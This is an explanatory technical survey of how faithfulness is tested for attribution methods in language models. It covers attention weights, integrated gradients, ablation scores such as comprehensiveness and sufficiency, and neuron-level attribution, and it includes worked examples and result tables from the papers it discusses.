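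Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the low correlations convincing but objected to the adversarial weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce them. A 179-word review has 179 weights and only one output number, so it is unsurprising that many combinations of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention may provide an explanation even if it is not the only one.

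Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. When they fixed all weights to be equal, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.942 to 0.934 for 20 Newsgroups. The weights therefore hardly matter for 20 Newsgroups, the task with the weakest correlations in Jain and Wallace's results, and Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded it from their remaining tests.

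They also trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary without an adversary. The weights were surprisingly stable for sentences from film reviews. They varied widely for records of patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for those records less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a complete adversarial model, rewarding it for matching the original predictions and for moving its weights away from the original weights:

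loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in weights

A larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the weights. These models matched the original F1 scores while their weights differed substantially, so adversarial weights exist even under the stricter rules. But these weights could not differ from the originals as much as Jain and Wallace's did, except on the film review sentences.

Last, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the attention weights contain information that another model can use. They trained a simple network that processes each word on its own, and used those weights to combine the words.

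| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

For diabetes, the F1 score was 0.753 with the original weights and 0.503 with the adversarial ones. Part of this gap is probably due to the choice of adversary, because at the λ used here the adversarial diabetes model itself scored 0.690, compared with 0.775 for the original model. The IMDB result is easier to interpret, because that adversary matched the original model's accuracy but its weights were still much less useful. Anaemia is an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to a few predictive words that any successful set of weights has to include.

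This is good evidence that learned weights reflect which words matter for the task. It is weaker evidence about why the original model made a particular prediction, since a simple network might benefit from weights that the recurrent model hardly relied on. The two sides also meant different things by "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for an output, while Wiegreffe and Pinter thought a plausible account could be enough for some purposes. They agreed that nobody should treat the weights as the only correct explanation of a prediction.

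The correlation argument has lost some of its force since then. Many attribution methods correlate poorly with one another, as Chaszczewicz notes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), so low agreement with gradients does not by itself show that attention is the method at fault. Some attention-based scores also seem to work in current transformers. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) score tokens by how consistently they receive the highest attention across layers. They report faithfulness comparable to more complex methods, with 22% less GPU memory and 30% lower latency.

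### When other tokens make up the difference

In attention self-repair, a situation described in *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025), attention weights identify relevant tokens that gradients and single removals miss. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we remove the score of either of the first two tokens before the softmax, the other's weight rises to 1 and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if we remove both.

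A fact that appears twice in a prompt can get an ablation score of zero in both places, even though each copy has an attention weight of 0.5.

The gradient fails for the same reason. Let z be the target, and let cⱼ be the rate at which z changes with the weight αⱼ. The gradient with respect to the score aⱼ that enters the softmax is

∂z/∂aⱼ = αⱼ (cⱼ − Σₖ αₖcₖ)

The sum is the weighted average of the rates. If all the positions with substantial weight have about the same rate, each of their rates is close to the average, so the difference is close to zero. The gradient through the softmax then almost vanishes for every component that helped produce those scores, however important the components were together.

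This could explain some of the disagreement found in 2019 between attention weights and word removal, but not the disagreement between attention weights and gradients, because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients.

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) changes only the backward pass, in three ways, so the model's predictions stay the same. The main change is to recompute the softmax at a higher temperature, dividing the scores by a number greater than 1, which makes the weights more equal. For example, suppose the scores are 4, 4 and 0 and the rates are 1, 1 and 0. The normal weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the formula gives the first token a gradient of 0.0045. At a temperature of 2, the weights are about 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the formula gives 0.030, before any overall scaling by the temperature. The third token now has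 enough weight to pull the average away from 1, so the two redundant tokens no longer cancel.

GIM also treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant. Otherwise, the gradient would reflect how normalisation scales up the remaining signal when one part shrinks. The third change halves gradients where the model multiplies two computed quantities, such as an attention weight and a value. Without this, gradient × input would assign x₁x₂ to each factor of a product x₁x₂, so the attributions would sum to twice the output.

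Edin and colleagues tested GIM by replacing the top-scoring tokens with spaces, a few more at a time, and averaging the relative fall in the output. These are the results for FEVER, a fact-checking task, where higher is better. AttnLRP is another method with special rules for the backward pass.

| Model | Gradient × input | IG | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.03 | 0.47 | – | 0.42 |
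| Gemma 2 9B | 0.06 | 0.32 | – | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

GIM is far better than gradient × input and usually better than IG, but its lead over AttnLRP is small. The higher temperature improved the results for most models but sometimes made them worse for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Edin and colleagues admit they can't show that correcting self-repair caused the improvement, because the temperature also changes the gradients in other ways.

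Whether redundant tokens should get credit depends on the question the scores are meant to answer. Edin and colleagues compare such tokens to two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment, each with a fatal shot. Both soldiers are responsible, even though the prisoner would have died if only one had fired. If the question is which single token can be safely deleted, a score of zero is correct for each copy, as long as the other copy stays.

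### Changing the weights directly

Changing attention weights inside a working model directly tests whether they drive its behaviour. Dangal and Shakya (2026) did this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help models carry information across a sentence, so they added a constant δ to the attention score of each of these function tokens before the softmax, in every layer and head.

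With δ = 2, the average attention to function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama 3.2 1B. These are relative increases of 16% and 24%, so the intervention did not move 16–24% of all attention. The results were mostly disappointing for the hypothesis:

| Model | Repeated runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
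| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Better by 1.6 points on average at distances of 10–30 tokens, worse by 0.3 at 40–90 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a computation without controlling it, and that function tokens matter through the information in their vectors. In another experiment, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random content words at random places. They argue that this supports their view, because an inserted comma adds a vector, while a larger δ only gives more weight to existing ones. But the commas and the random words were inserted in different places, so placement may explain part of the difference.

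The intervention is weaker evidence than it appears. Adding a δ of 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4. If function tokens held 40% of a head's weight, their share should rise to about 83%, far more than the measured increase. The starting value for OPT-1.3B also equals the average that Dangal and Shakya report for all tokens five positions back, so the check may have included content words. They did not repeat the check at longer distances, where most of the null results are.

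It is also unclear what Dangal and Shakya measured. They report the effects as changes in "degradation" but don't define the term for this experiment. Elsewhere in the paper, it means how far attention at a given distance has fallen relative to attention five tokens back. If it means the same here, an increase in attention at both distances could leave that ratio unchanged, and the null results would then be weak evidence about the models' predictions.

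A separate test measured the models' predictions. Each prompt contained four facts about invented names, and a model succeeded if it ranked the correct name above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and Llama 3.2 1B in 58.5%. This result agrees with what the decline in attention would predict, because attention falls off more steeply in the Llama model, although Dangal and Shakya say the opposite. A better argument for their view is that both models did worse at 10 tokens than at 80, even though attention is much higher at 10. But the prompts with longer distances also had more text between the competing facts, which may have made the facts easier to tell apart.

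Even a clean null result for function tokens would not make attention weights irrelevant, since more weight on an unhelpful vector should not be expected to help. To a first approximation, position j contributes αⱼcⱼ to the target through a given head, where αⱼ is the attention weight and cⱼ is as in the formula for self-repair. If the weight is zero, the position contributes nothing through that head, but the weight alone does not measure the position's effect, because cⱼ can be large, close to zero or negative. Methods that save memory by deleting stored tokens with low attention rely on the weight alone, and Dangal and Shakya warn that they may discard tokens the model still needs.

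## Testing whether the selected inputs matter

To test a selection of tokens, we can run the model again without them, or with nothing else. Two scores based on these tests became standard with ERASER, a benchmark from 2020. Let p(x) be the probability of an answer given the full text x, and let r be the selected tokens:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

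A good selection has high comprehensiveness, because the answer depends on it, and low sufficiency, because it supports the answer by itself. For "The plot was not dull", the invented removal scores selected "not" and "dull", while attention and gradients selected "plot" and "dull". Suppose the full sentence has a 0.90 probability of being "positive". This probability and the others here are also invented.

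| Selection | What remains without it | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, dull | The plot was | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| plot, dull | The was not | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

The pair "not" and "dull" scores far better on sufficiency, but the pair that would mislead a reader scores slightly better on comprehensiveness. Removing "not" and "dull" leaves a neutral sentence, while removing the misleading pair leaves "The was not", a broken fragment with a stray negation.

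### Scores for whole passages

When a prompt contains retrieved documents, researchers often score sentences or passages instead of tokens. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, describe two common tests for this setting. The top-k drop is comprehensiveness measured in log-probability:

drop@k = log p(response | full context) − log p(response | context without the k top segments)

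If removing the top segment lowers the probability of a response from 0.8 to 0.1, drop@1 is log 8, or about 2.1.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. It takes many random subsets of the context, adds up the attribution scores of the segments in each subset, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the response's actual log-probabilities. Suppose segments A, B and C have scores of 5, 3 and 1:

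| Segments kept | Sum of scores | Actual log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | −2.0 |
| A and C | 6 | −3.0 |
| B and C | 4 | −2.5 |
| C | 1 | −9.0 |

The sums rank the subsets 1, 2, 3, 4, but the actual log-probabilities rank them 1, 3, 2, 4. Two subsets are each off by one place, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (1 + 1) / (4 × 15) = 0.8. A real test would use many more subsets. Because the prediction adds separate scores, it cannot fully capture redundancy between passages.

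### Why random selections are needed

As Madsen and colleagues' validity condition implies, removing tokens can lower a probability by making the text unfamiliar to the model as well as by removing information. Suppose that removing the top 20% of tokens lowers a probability from 0.90 to 0.40, and removing a random 20% lowers it to 0.45. Removing the top tokens then lowers the probability by only 0.05 more than removing random ones. The random selection must be the same size, because removing more text does more damage.

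*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) shows how much a comparison with random steps can change the verdict. It tests which steps of a model's written reasoning matter, across 120 combinations of model, task and metric. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, the selected steps had a comprehensiveness of 0.95, which looks nearly perfect, but they beat random steps only 19% of the time. The raw score and the comparison with random steps led to different verdicts in 53 of the 120 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable.

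Random selections control for the amount of text but not for its form. If the selected tokens make up a phrase, such as "not dull", they keep some grammar that scattered tokens lack, so part of their advantage may come from being easier to read.

### Changing the way text is removed

ICE (Intervention-Consistent Explanation) applies the random control to single tokens. It keeps the top 20% of tokens, removes the others, and computes how much of the prediction survives:

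retention = (s(kept tokens) − s(empty input)) / (s(full input) − s(empty input))

Here s is the model's prediction score. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, and with an empty input it is 0.50. Retention is therefore 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79. ICE repeats this with 50 random sets of words of the same size. The explanation has higher retention than 46 of them, a win rate of 92%.

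ICE can also remove tokens by retrieval infill, which replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset. The example then becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". The score falls to 0.61, retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%, although the explanation has not changed.

A win rate on one text is weak evidence. With 46 wins out of 50, the p-value is (1 + 4) / 51, or about 0.10. Basu and Chakraborty therefore used 500 texts per dataset. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: sentiment in short texts (SST-2), sentiment in long reviews (IMDb), news topics (AG News), and whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI). They used two scorers, a plain gradient and attention weights averaged over all layers and heads, for a total of 56 configurations.

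Under deletion, 18 of the 56 win rates were below 50%, meaning that random tokens usually preserved the prediction better than the explanation did. Fourteen of these came from gradients and four from attention. Basu and Chakraborty report that the gradients often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. However, six of the 18 win rates were within three points of 50%, so sampling noise could explain them. Ties also count as losses, so for a text of five tokens, where 20% is a single token, even a random explanation would win only 40% of the time.

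Some verdicts depended heavily on how the tokens were removed:

| Model and task | Scorer | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, e-SNLI | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IMDb | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention does slightly better than the gradient under deletion, but much worse than the gradient and somewhat worse than random under infill. Neither result is obviously the right one, because deletion leaves fragments and infill adds words that may support a different answer. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap between them as a sign of uncertainty. Such gaps were not typical, and switching methods moved five of the 28 attention configurations across the 55% threshold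 that they use as the minimum for positive evidence.

Replacing tokens with a marker for unknown words can be even worse. For GPT-2 on SST-2, it cut attention's win rate from 59.8% to 12.9%.

The win rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. GPT-2's gradient scores on e-SNLI had win rates of 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6% with three different prompts. But GPT-2's accuracy on this three-way task was 31% to 34%, about the same as guessing, so there may have been little reasoning for an explanation to capture.

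Basu and Chakraborty also measured how closely the selected words matched those that people had marked on e-SNLI. For three models, they found no detectable correlation between this agreement and the win rate. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness.

None of these results applies directly to integrated gradients (IG). ICE's gradient scorer uses a single gradient, and Basu and Chakraborty left IG out for models with 7 billion parameters or more because it needed too much memory. They tested it on the much smaller BERT, where it came second of four methods on SST-2, e-SNLI and a yes/no question task. It came last on IMDb, with a sufficiency score of 0.149 against 0.519 for the plain gradient. (Higher is better in this version of the score.) IG did not beat random selections by a statistically significant margin on any text in any of the five datasets.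 Basu and Chakraborty call IG's results on such models strong, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

### Integrated gradients against attention

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared IG and attention directly on larger models. They removed tokens by setting their embeddings to zero and measured the probability of the correct next token. Disruption is that probability after zeroing the K highest-scoring tokens, so lower is better. Recovery is the probability after zeroing all the others, so higher is better. The figures are areas under the curves of these scores across values of K, apparently as percentages of the original probability. The total is recovery minus disruption.

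Each cell gives the disruption, recovery and total for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Known 1000 consists of factual statements to complete, and SQuAD consists of questions about paragraphs.

| Score | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.2 / 22.8 / 8.6 | 50.6 / 52.4 / 1.8 | 84.4 / 85.9 / 1.5 |
| Mean attention | 6.6 / 25.8 / 19.2 | 17.1 / 89.5 / 72.4 | 79.9 / 91.4 / 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 13.3 / 15.7 / 2.5 | 40.6 / 69.4 / 28.9 | 85.3 / 92.5 / 7.1 |
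| Gradient | 12.1 / 22.9 / 10.8 | 50.0 / 46.7 / −3.3 | 84.5 / 84.6 / 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 12.6 / 21.3 / 8.7 | 34.1 / 63.2 / 29.2 | 82.7 / 84.3 / 1.7 |
| IG | 9.9 / 24.5 / 14.6 | 17.9 / 79.5 / 61.6 | 81.3 / 92.4 / 11.1 |

IG beats rollout and the single-gradient scores on all three datasets, but a plain average of attention weights beats IG on all three. The gap on IMDb is too small to mean much. Sentiment in IMDb reviews is spread over many words, so the probability stays high whichever tokens the test removes.

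The baseline for these totals is the random row, not zero. On Known 1000, random scores reach 8.6, so rollout's 2.5 is worse than chance. A likely cause is rollout's bias towards early tokens in models that generate text.

The totals for other models show a similar pattern, with exceptions:

| Model | Task | Random | Mean attention | Rollout | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Known 1000 | 7.5 | 19.1 | 0.7 | 13.7 |
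| Llama 2 7B | SQuAD | 1.3 | 27.9 | 4.7 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | IMDb | −1.2 | 31.9 | −27.8 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | Known 1000 | 8.1 | 12.9 | −3.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | SQuAD | 1.1 | 79.9 | 22.3 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Known 1000 | 9.8 | 21.0 | −8.3 | 9.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Known 1000 | 6.7 | 23.7 | 0.7 | 28.4 |
| Mistral 7B | SQuAD | 0.1 | 55.2 | 28.9 | 47.3 |

Across both tables, mean attention beats IG in 10 of 11 cases, and IG beats rollout in 10 of 11. On Known 1000, IG does about as well as random scores for both Qwen models.

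This is the clearest evidence so far that averaged attention weights can find important tokens in current models. The result fits the tasks, since a model that answers a question about a paragraph has to retrieve the answer from a particular place, which attention heads do. It is weaker evidence against IG in general. Jantsch and colleagues ran each experiment once and do not state IG's baseline or number of steps, both of which can change its scores a lot. They mainly wanted to test their own new method, which had the highest total on all three datasets for Llama 3.1.

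### Keeping the same amount of text

Tests that remove the top K tokens use only the order of the scores, while soft erasure also uses their size. It scales the scores to between 0 and 1, then keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its scaled score and otherwise replaces it with zeros. The Hellinger distance H compares the next-token probabilities before and after erasure. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no token is possible under both.

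soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H_keep) / H₀

soft comprehensiveness = H_remove / H₀

H₀ is the distance after zeroing the entire input. H_keep is the distance when each token i is kept with probability sᵢ, and H_remove is the distance when it is kept with probability 1 − sᵢ. Higher is better for both scores computed from these distances.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* identifies a flaw in this procedure. A method with higher average scores keeps more words, which usually preserves more of the prediction. On IMDb reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and IG kept 18, so random scores had better soft sufficiency (0.132 against 0.089).

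The proposed remedy raises every token's score to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a fixed value π. Suppose a method gives four tokens scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.325. For π = 0.5, α is 1/2. The scores become 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.5 and keep their order. Repeating this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a curve for each method, and the area under the curve is the method's overall score.

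With this correction, IG and attention scored almost the same on soft sufficiency. Averaged over five datasets, IG scored 0.504 and attention 0.493 for one model, and 0.458 and 0.461 for the other. Random attributions scored clearly lower, at 0.427 and 0.365.

On soft comprehensiveness, IG's lead over attention for one model comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which all scores were much higher than elsewhere. With BoolQ included, IG scored 0.864, attention 0.768 and random 0.779. Without it, the averages are 0.54 for IG, 0.57 for attention and 0.50 for random. For the other model, IG and random both scored 0.499 and attention scored 0.507, so the test hardly separates them.

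Even on soft sufficiency, the methods generally beat random scores only when more than half of the words stayed in the text. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to keep only a small fraction of a prompt, but it may mean that models need ordinary context words to do the task at all.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can test attribution scores without removing inputs by building tasks in which they know what the model must use. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) did this for in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. In one task, "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" fit both adding two letters and doubling the number of letters. A single example, "vvv → vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. A good attribution method should give that example one of the highest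 scores.

Ye and colleagues trained six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the tasks and counted only cases where the model answered correctly. The length of the plain gradient often identified the decisive example better than IG or attention. Erasing each example in turn generally worked best. They expected this because the task becomes ambiguous again without the decisive example. No method worked reliably across tasks and models, and some failed even when the model only had to look up a value stated in the prompt. The gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models.

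Datta, Wang and colleagues, in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, reach the more favourable conclusion that IG reliably captures how much individual examples influence a prediction. They also report that later examples generally get higher scores. Methods that do not use gradients also score later examples higher, which suggests that the models do rely on them more.

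Both findings can be true. IG may track influence fairly well when many examples each contribute a little, but be worse than a plain gradient at finding one decisive example.

### Why the rankings differ

One reason is that the methods did not all explain the same target. Ye and colleagues applied the plain gradient to a contrastive target, the probability of the right answer minus that of the answer under the rival rule, but applied IG only to the probability of the right answer. A contrastive target suits a task about choosing between two rules, so some of the gradient's advantage may come from the target. Because IG is linear, they could have computed a contrastive version by subtracting the rival answer's attributions from the right answer's.

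The settings for IG also vary. Ye and colleagues used zero vectors as the baseline. The equal-retention study used 16 steps to save memory, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary.

Another reason is that some tests closely resemble the methods they evaluate. Trinh and colleagues compared ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of random removals, with AttriBoT, which estimates the effect of removing one segment at a time. On questions from the TyDiQA dataset with Qwen3 8B, AttriBoT had the higher drop@1 (99.8 against 61.7) and ContextCite the slightly higher LDS (0.96 against 0.94). Each method did better on the test that matches its procedure. For the same reason, IG with a zero baseline should do relatively well when a test replaces tokens with zero vectors.

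The type of task probably matters as well. Mean attention beat IG for every model tested on SQuAD, where the answer is in one place in a paragraph. On IMDb, where the evidence is spread out, its lead was large for Llama 2 but negligible for Llama 3.1. When models had to compare examples to infer a rule, Ye and colleagues found that the plain gradient often did better than attention. These differences make a general ranking of IG, gradients and attention unconvincing. We would learn more from a comparison that held the target, removal method and amount of text constant on one set of models than from another benchmark that changed all of them together.

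### Preferences for words and positions

An attribution method may give certain words or positions higher scores regardless of what the model has learned. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this by training BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. Because no word or position carried information about the label, an unbiased method should give each word and each position the highest score about equally often over many sequences.

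The Jensen–Shannon distance measures the departure from an even spread. It is 0 for a perfectly even spread and at most 1. A method that always chose the first of 20 tokens would score about 0.92. Each cell gives the results for BERT and ModernBERT, combined over ten training runs.

| Preference | Sequences made of | Gradient | IG, not multiplied by input | IG, multiplied by input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
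| Position | "table", "the" and periods | 0.39 / 0.24 | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.11 |
| Position | Periods and commas | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.31 / 0.34 |
| Position | Different punctuation marks | 0.44 / 0.05 | 0.23 / 0.04 | 0.31 / 0.09 |
| Word | "table", "the" and periods | 0.04 / 0.30 | 0.03 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.21 |
| Word | Periods and commas | 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.04 / 0.11 |
| Word | Different punctuation marks | 0.34 / 0.56 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.19 / 0.21 |

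The last column is probably closest to the usual definition of IG. IG's preferences are usually weaker than the plain gradient's, but far from zero. With periods and commas, the gradient on ModernBERT strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Gradients in ICE similarly selected function words at the start of sentences.

Kamp and colleagues conclude that the preferences come from the attribution methods, but their evidence is incomplete. A model trained on random labels may still be most sensitive to its first token, in which case the gradient would reflect a real property of the model. The methods do differ in their preferences, however, so at least some of the preference depends on the choice of method.

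Sufficiency and comprehensiveness could not detect any of this. On the sequences of different punctuation marks, both scores were between −0.07 and 0.01 for all six methods, because removing tokens hardly affects a model that has learned nothing useful.

A method's preference for certain classes of words can also matter when a task has a clear signal. Kamp and colleagues trained the same models to recognise statements about causes, and the models did this almost perfectly. For ModernBERT, IG's top tokens included causal verbs such as "made" and "changed", but also punctuation and articles. Choosing whole phrases may help. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens found that methods favour different classes of words, but that these differences shrink when the methods are compared on phrases instead of single tokens.

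### When the model already knows the answer

Removing a passage shows whether the model needed it for a particular answer. If the model learned the same fact in training, it may give the same answer without the passage, which then gets a score near zero even though it supports the answer. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the command df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library. A model that learned this in training may not need the document to answer correctly.

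Researchers tested four attribution methods by controlling what the models knew. They wrote contexts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, and each context had three segments from one collection of documents and three from another. They then trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on the first collection only, and compared the attribution scores before and after training. The methods included ContextCite and AttriBoT, but not integrated gradients or attention weights.

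The rankings changed a great deal. The rank-biased overlap between the rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56. This measure gives the top places the most weight, and a score of 1 means the rankings are identical. With the weighting that Trinh and colleagues used, two random orders of six segments would score about 0.3, so the lowest figures are close to chance.

Training also changes a model in other ways, so some of the instability may be unrelated to the overlap in knowledge. A comparison with models trained on unrelated documents would help separate the two causes. Trinh and colleagues do provide some evidence that the overlap plays a part. Scores from the three methods that use the response's log-probability fell after training, as we would expect if the models relied less on the context.

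The scores also failed to show which segments came from the training documents. Trinh and colleagues used simple rules to convert the scores into labels, assuming that a relevant segment with little effect must duplicate information from the model's training. The best accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing, and other cut-offs did no better.

Redundancy in the context causes a related problem. For Qwen3 32B before the extra training, the three segments ranked highest by a method called TracLLM alone gave the full accuracy gain from the context. Removing them lost only 44% of that gain, because the other three segments supplied much of the same information.

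IG would probably have similar difficulties. Suppose the log-probability of an answer is −0.1 with a document and −0.2 with the baseline in its place. By completeness, the document's scores add up to only 0.1, even if the answer appears in it explicitly. If the model had not learned the fact and the baseline log-probability were −5 instead, the scores would add up to 4.9. Attention weights have no such constraint, so the model could attend heavily to the document in either case, and the weights would not show whether it could have answered without it.

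A score near zero can be correct as a measure of whether the answer would change without the document. But someone who treats it as a measure of whether the document supports the answer may discard a source that a reader needs to verify that answer. Support depends only on the two texts, so a reader can check it by comparing them, without knowing how the model works.

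## Scoring neurons, heads and other internal units

When a model answers from what it learned in training, scores for the prompt cannot show where the answer came from. Researchers therefore also score units inside the model, such as attention heads and neurons. In each layer, the attention heads mix information between positions, and then the feed-forward part, called the MLP, processes each position separately. The neurons are in the MLPs, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 of them.

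There are two ways to take a neuron's activation from a baseline to its actual value. We can change the input, which changes the activation through the earlier units, or we can change the activation directly and keep the input fixed.

### Changing the input or changing the unit

Conductance changes the input. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use the chain rule to find how much of the integrated gradients (IG) credit flows through a unit y:

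Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

This formula needs the gradient of every unit with respect to every input, which was slow enough that they limited one experiment to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. The terms (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂y/∂xᵢ add up to the rate at which y changes along the path, so

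Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα ≈ Σₖ (∂F/∂y at step k) × (yₖ − yₖ₋₁)

At each step, a program only has to record each unit's activation and multiply its change since the previous step by its gradient. Scoring all units together takes about as much compute as one ordinary IG map. Many recent papers use a variant called IG-inputs, which multiplies each unit's average gradient by its total change.

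Activation-path IG changes the unit. It moves y from a reference value y′ to its actual value while the input stays the same:

IGact(y) = (y − y′) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y at y′ + α(y − y′)) dα = F(x) − F(x with y set to y′)

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the exact score is the effect of replacing the unit, just as sequential IG gives the effect of replacing a word.

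Measuring this effect directly is called activation patching. The reference value usually comes from a second prompt, such as "The keys to the cabinet" when the original is "The key to the cabinet". *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the number of forward passes grows with the number of prompts times the number of units. Patching every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B at one position would take about 46 million passes for 100 prompts.

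Attribution patching replaces all these runs with one gradient, taken at the actual input:

AtP(y) = (y − y′) × ∂F/∂y

According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The formula is gradient × input with a nonzero reference value.

### One network, several answers

Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

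a = x, b = ReLU(x − 1), F = min(a + b, 2)

As x rises from 0 to 2, a rises from 0 to 2 and b from 0 to 1. The output rises from 0 to 2 by x = 1.5 and then stays flat.

Conductance counts a unit's changes only while the output still responds. When the output levels off, unit a has risen by 1.5 and b, which starts to rise at x = 1, has risen by 0.5, so these are their scores. For activation-path IG, setting a to 0 while b stays at 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1, so a scores 1. Setting b to 0 while a stays at 2 changes nothing, so b scores 0. Attribution patching gives both units a score of 0 because the gradient at the actual input is zero.

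| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| IG-inputs | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Activation-path IG, one unit at a time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Activation-path IG, both units together | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving both units together treats the hidden layer as if it were the input, and it needs far fewer gradients than moving each unit along its own path. But the scores no longer equal the effects of replacing each unit alone.

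The methods also keep different axioms:

| Property | Conductance | Activation-path IG, one unit at a time | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in a layer add up to the change in output | yes | no | no |
| Scores for a weighted sum of targets are the weighted sum of the scores | yes | yes | yes |
| A unit that never affects the output scores zero | yes | yes | yes |
| A unit scores above or below zero if replacing it alone changes the output | no | yes | no |

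The first "yes" holds only if all the information passes through the scored layer. This condition often fails in transformers, because much of the information bypasses the neurons of any one layer.

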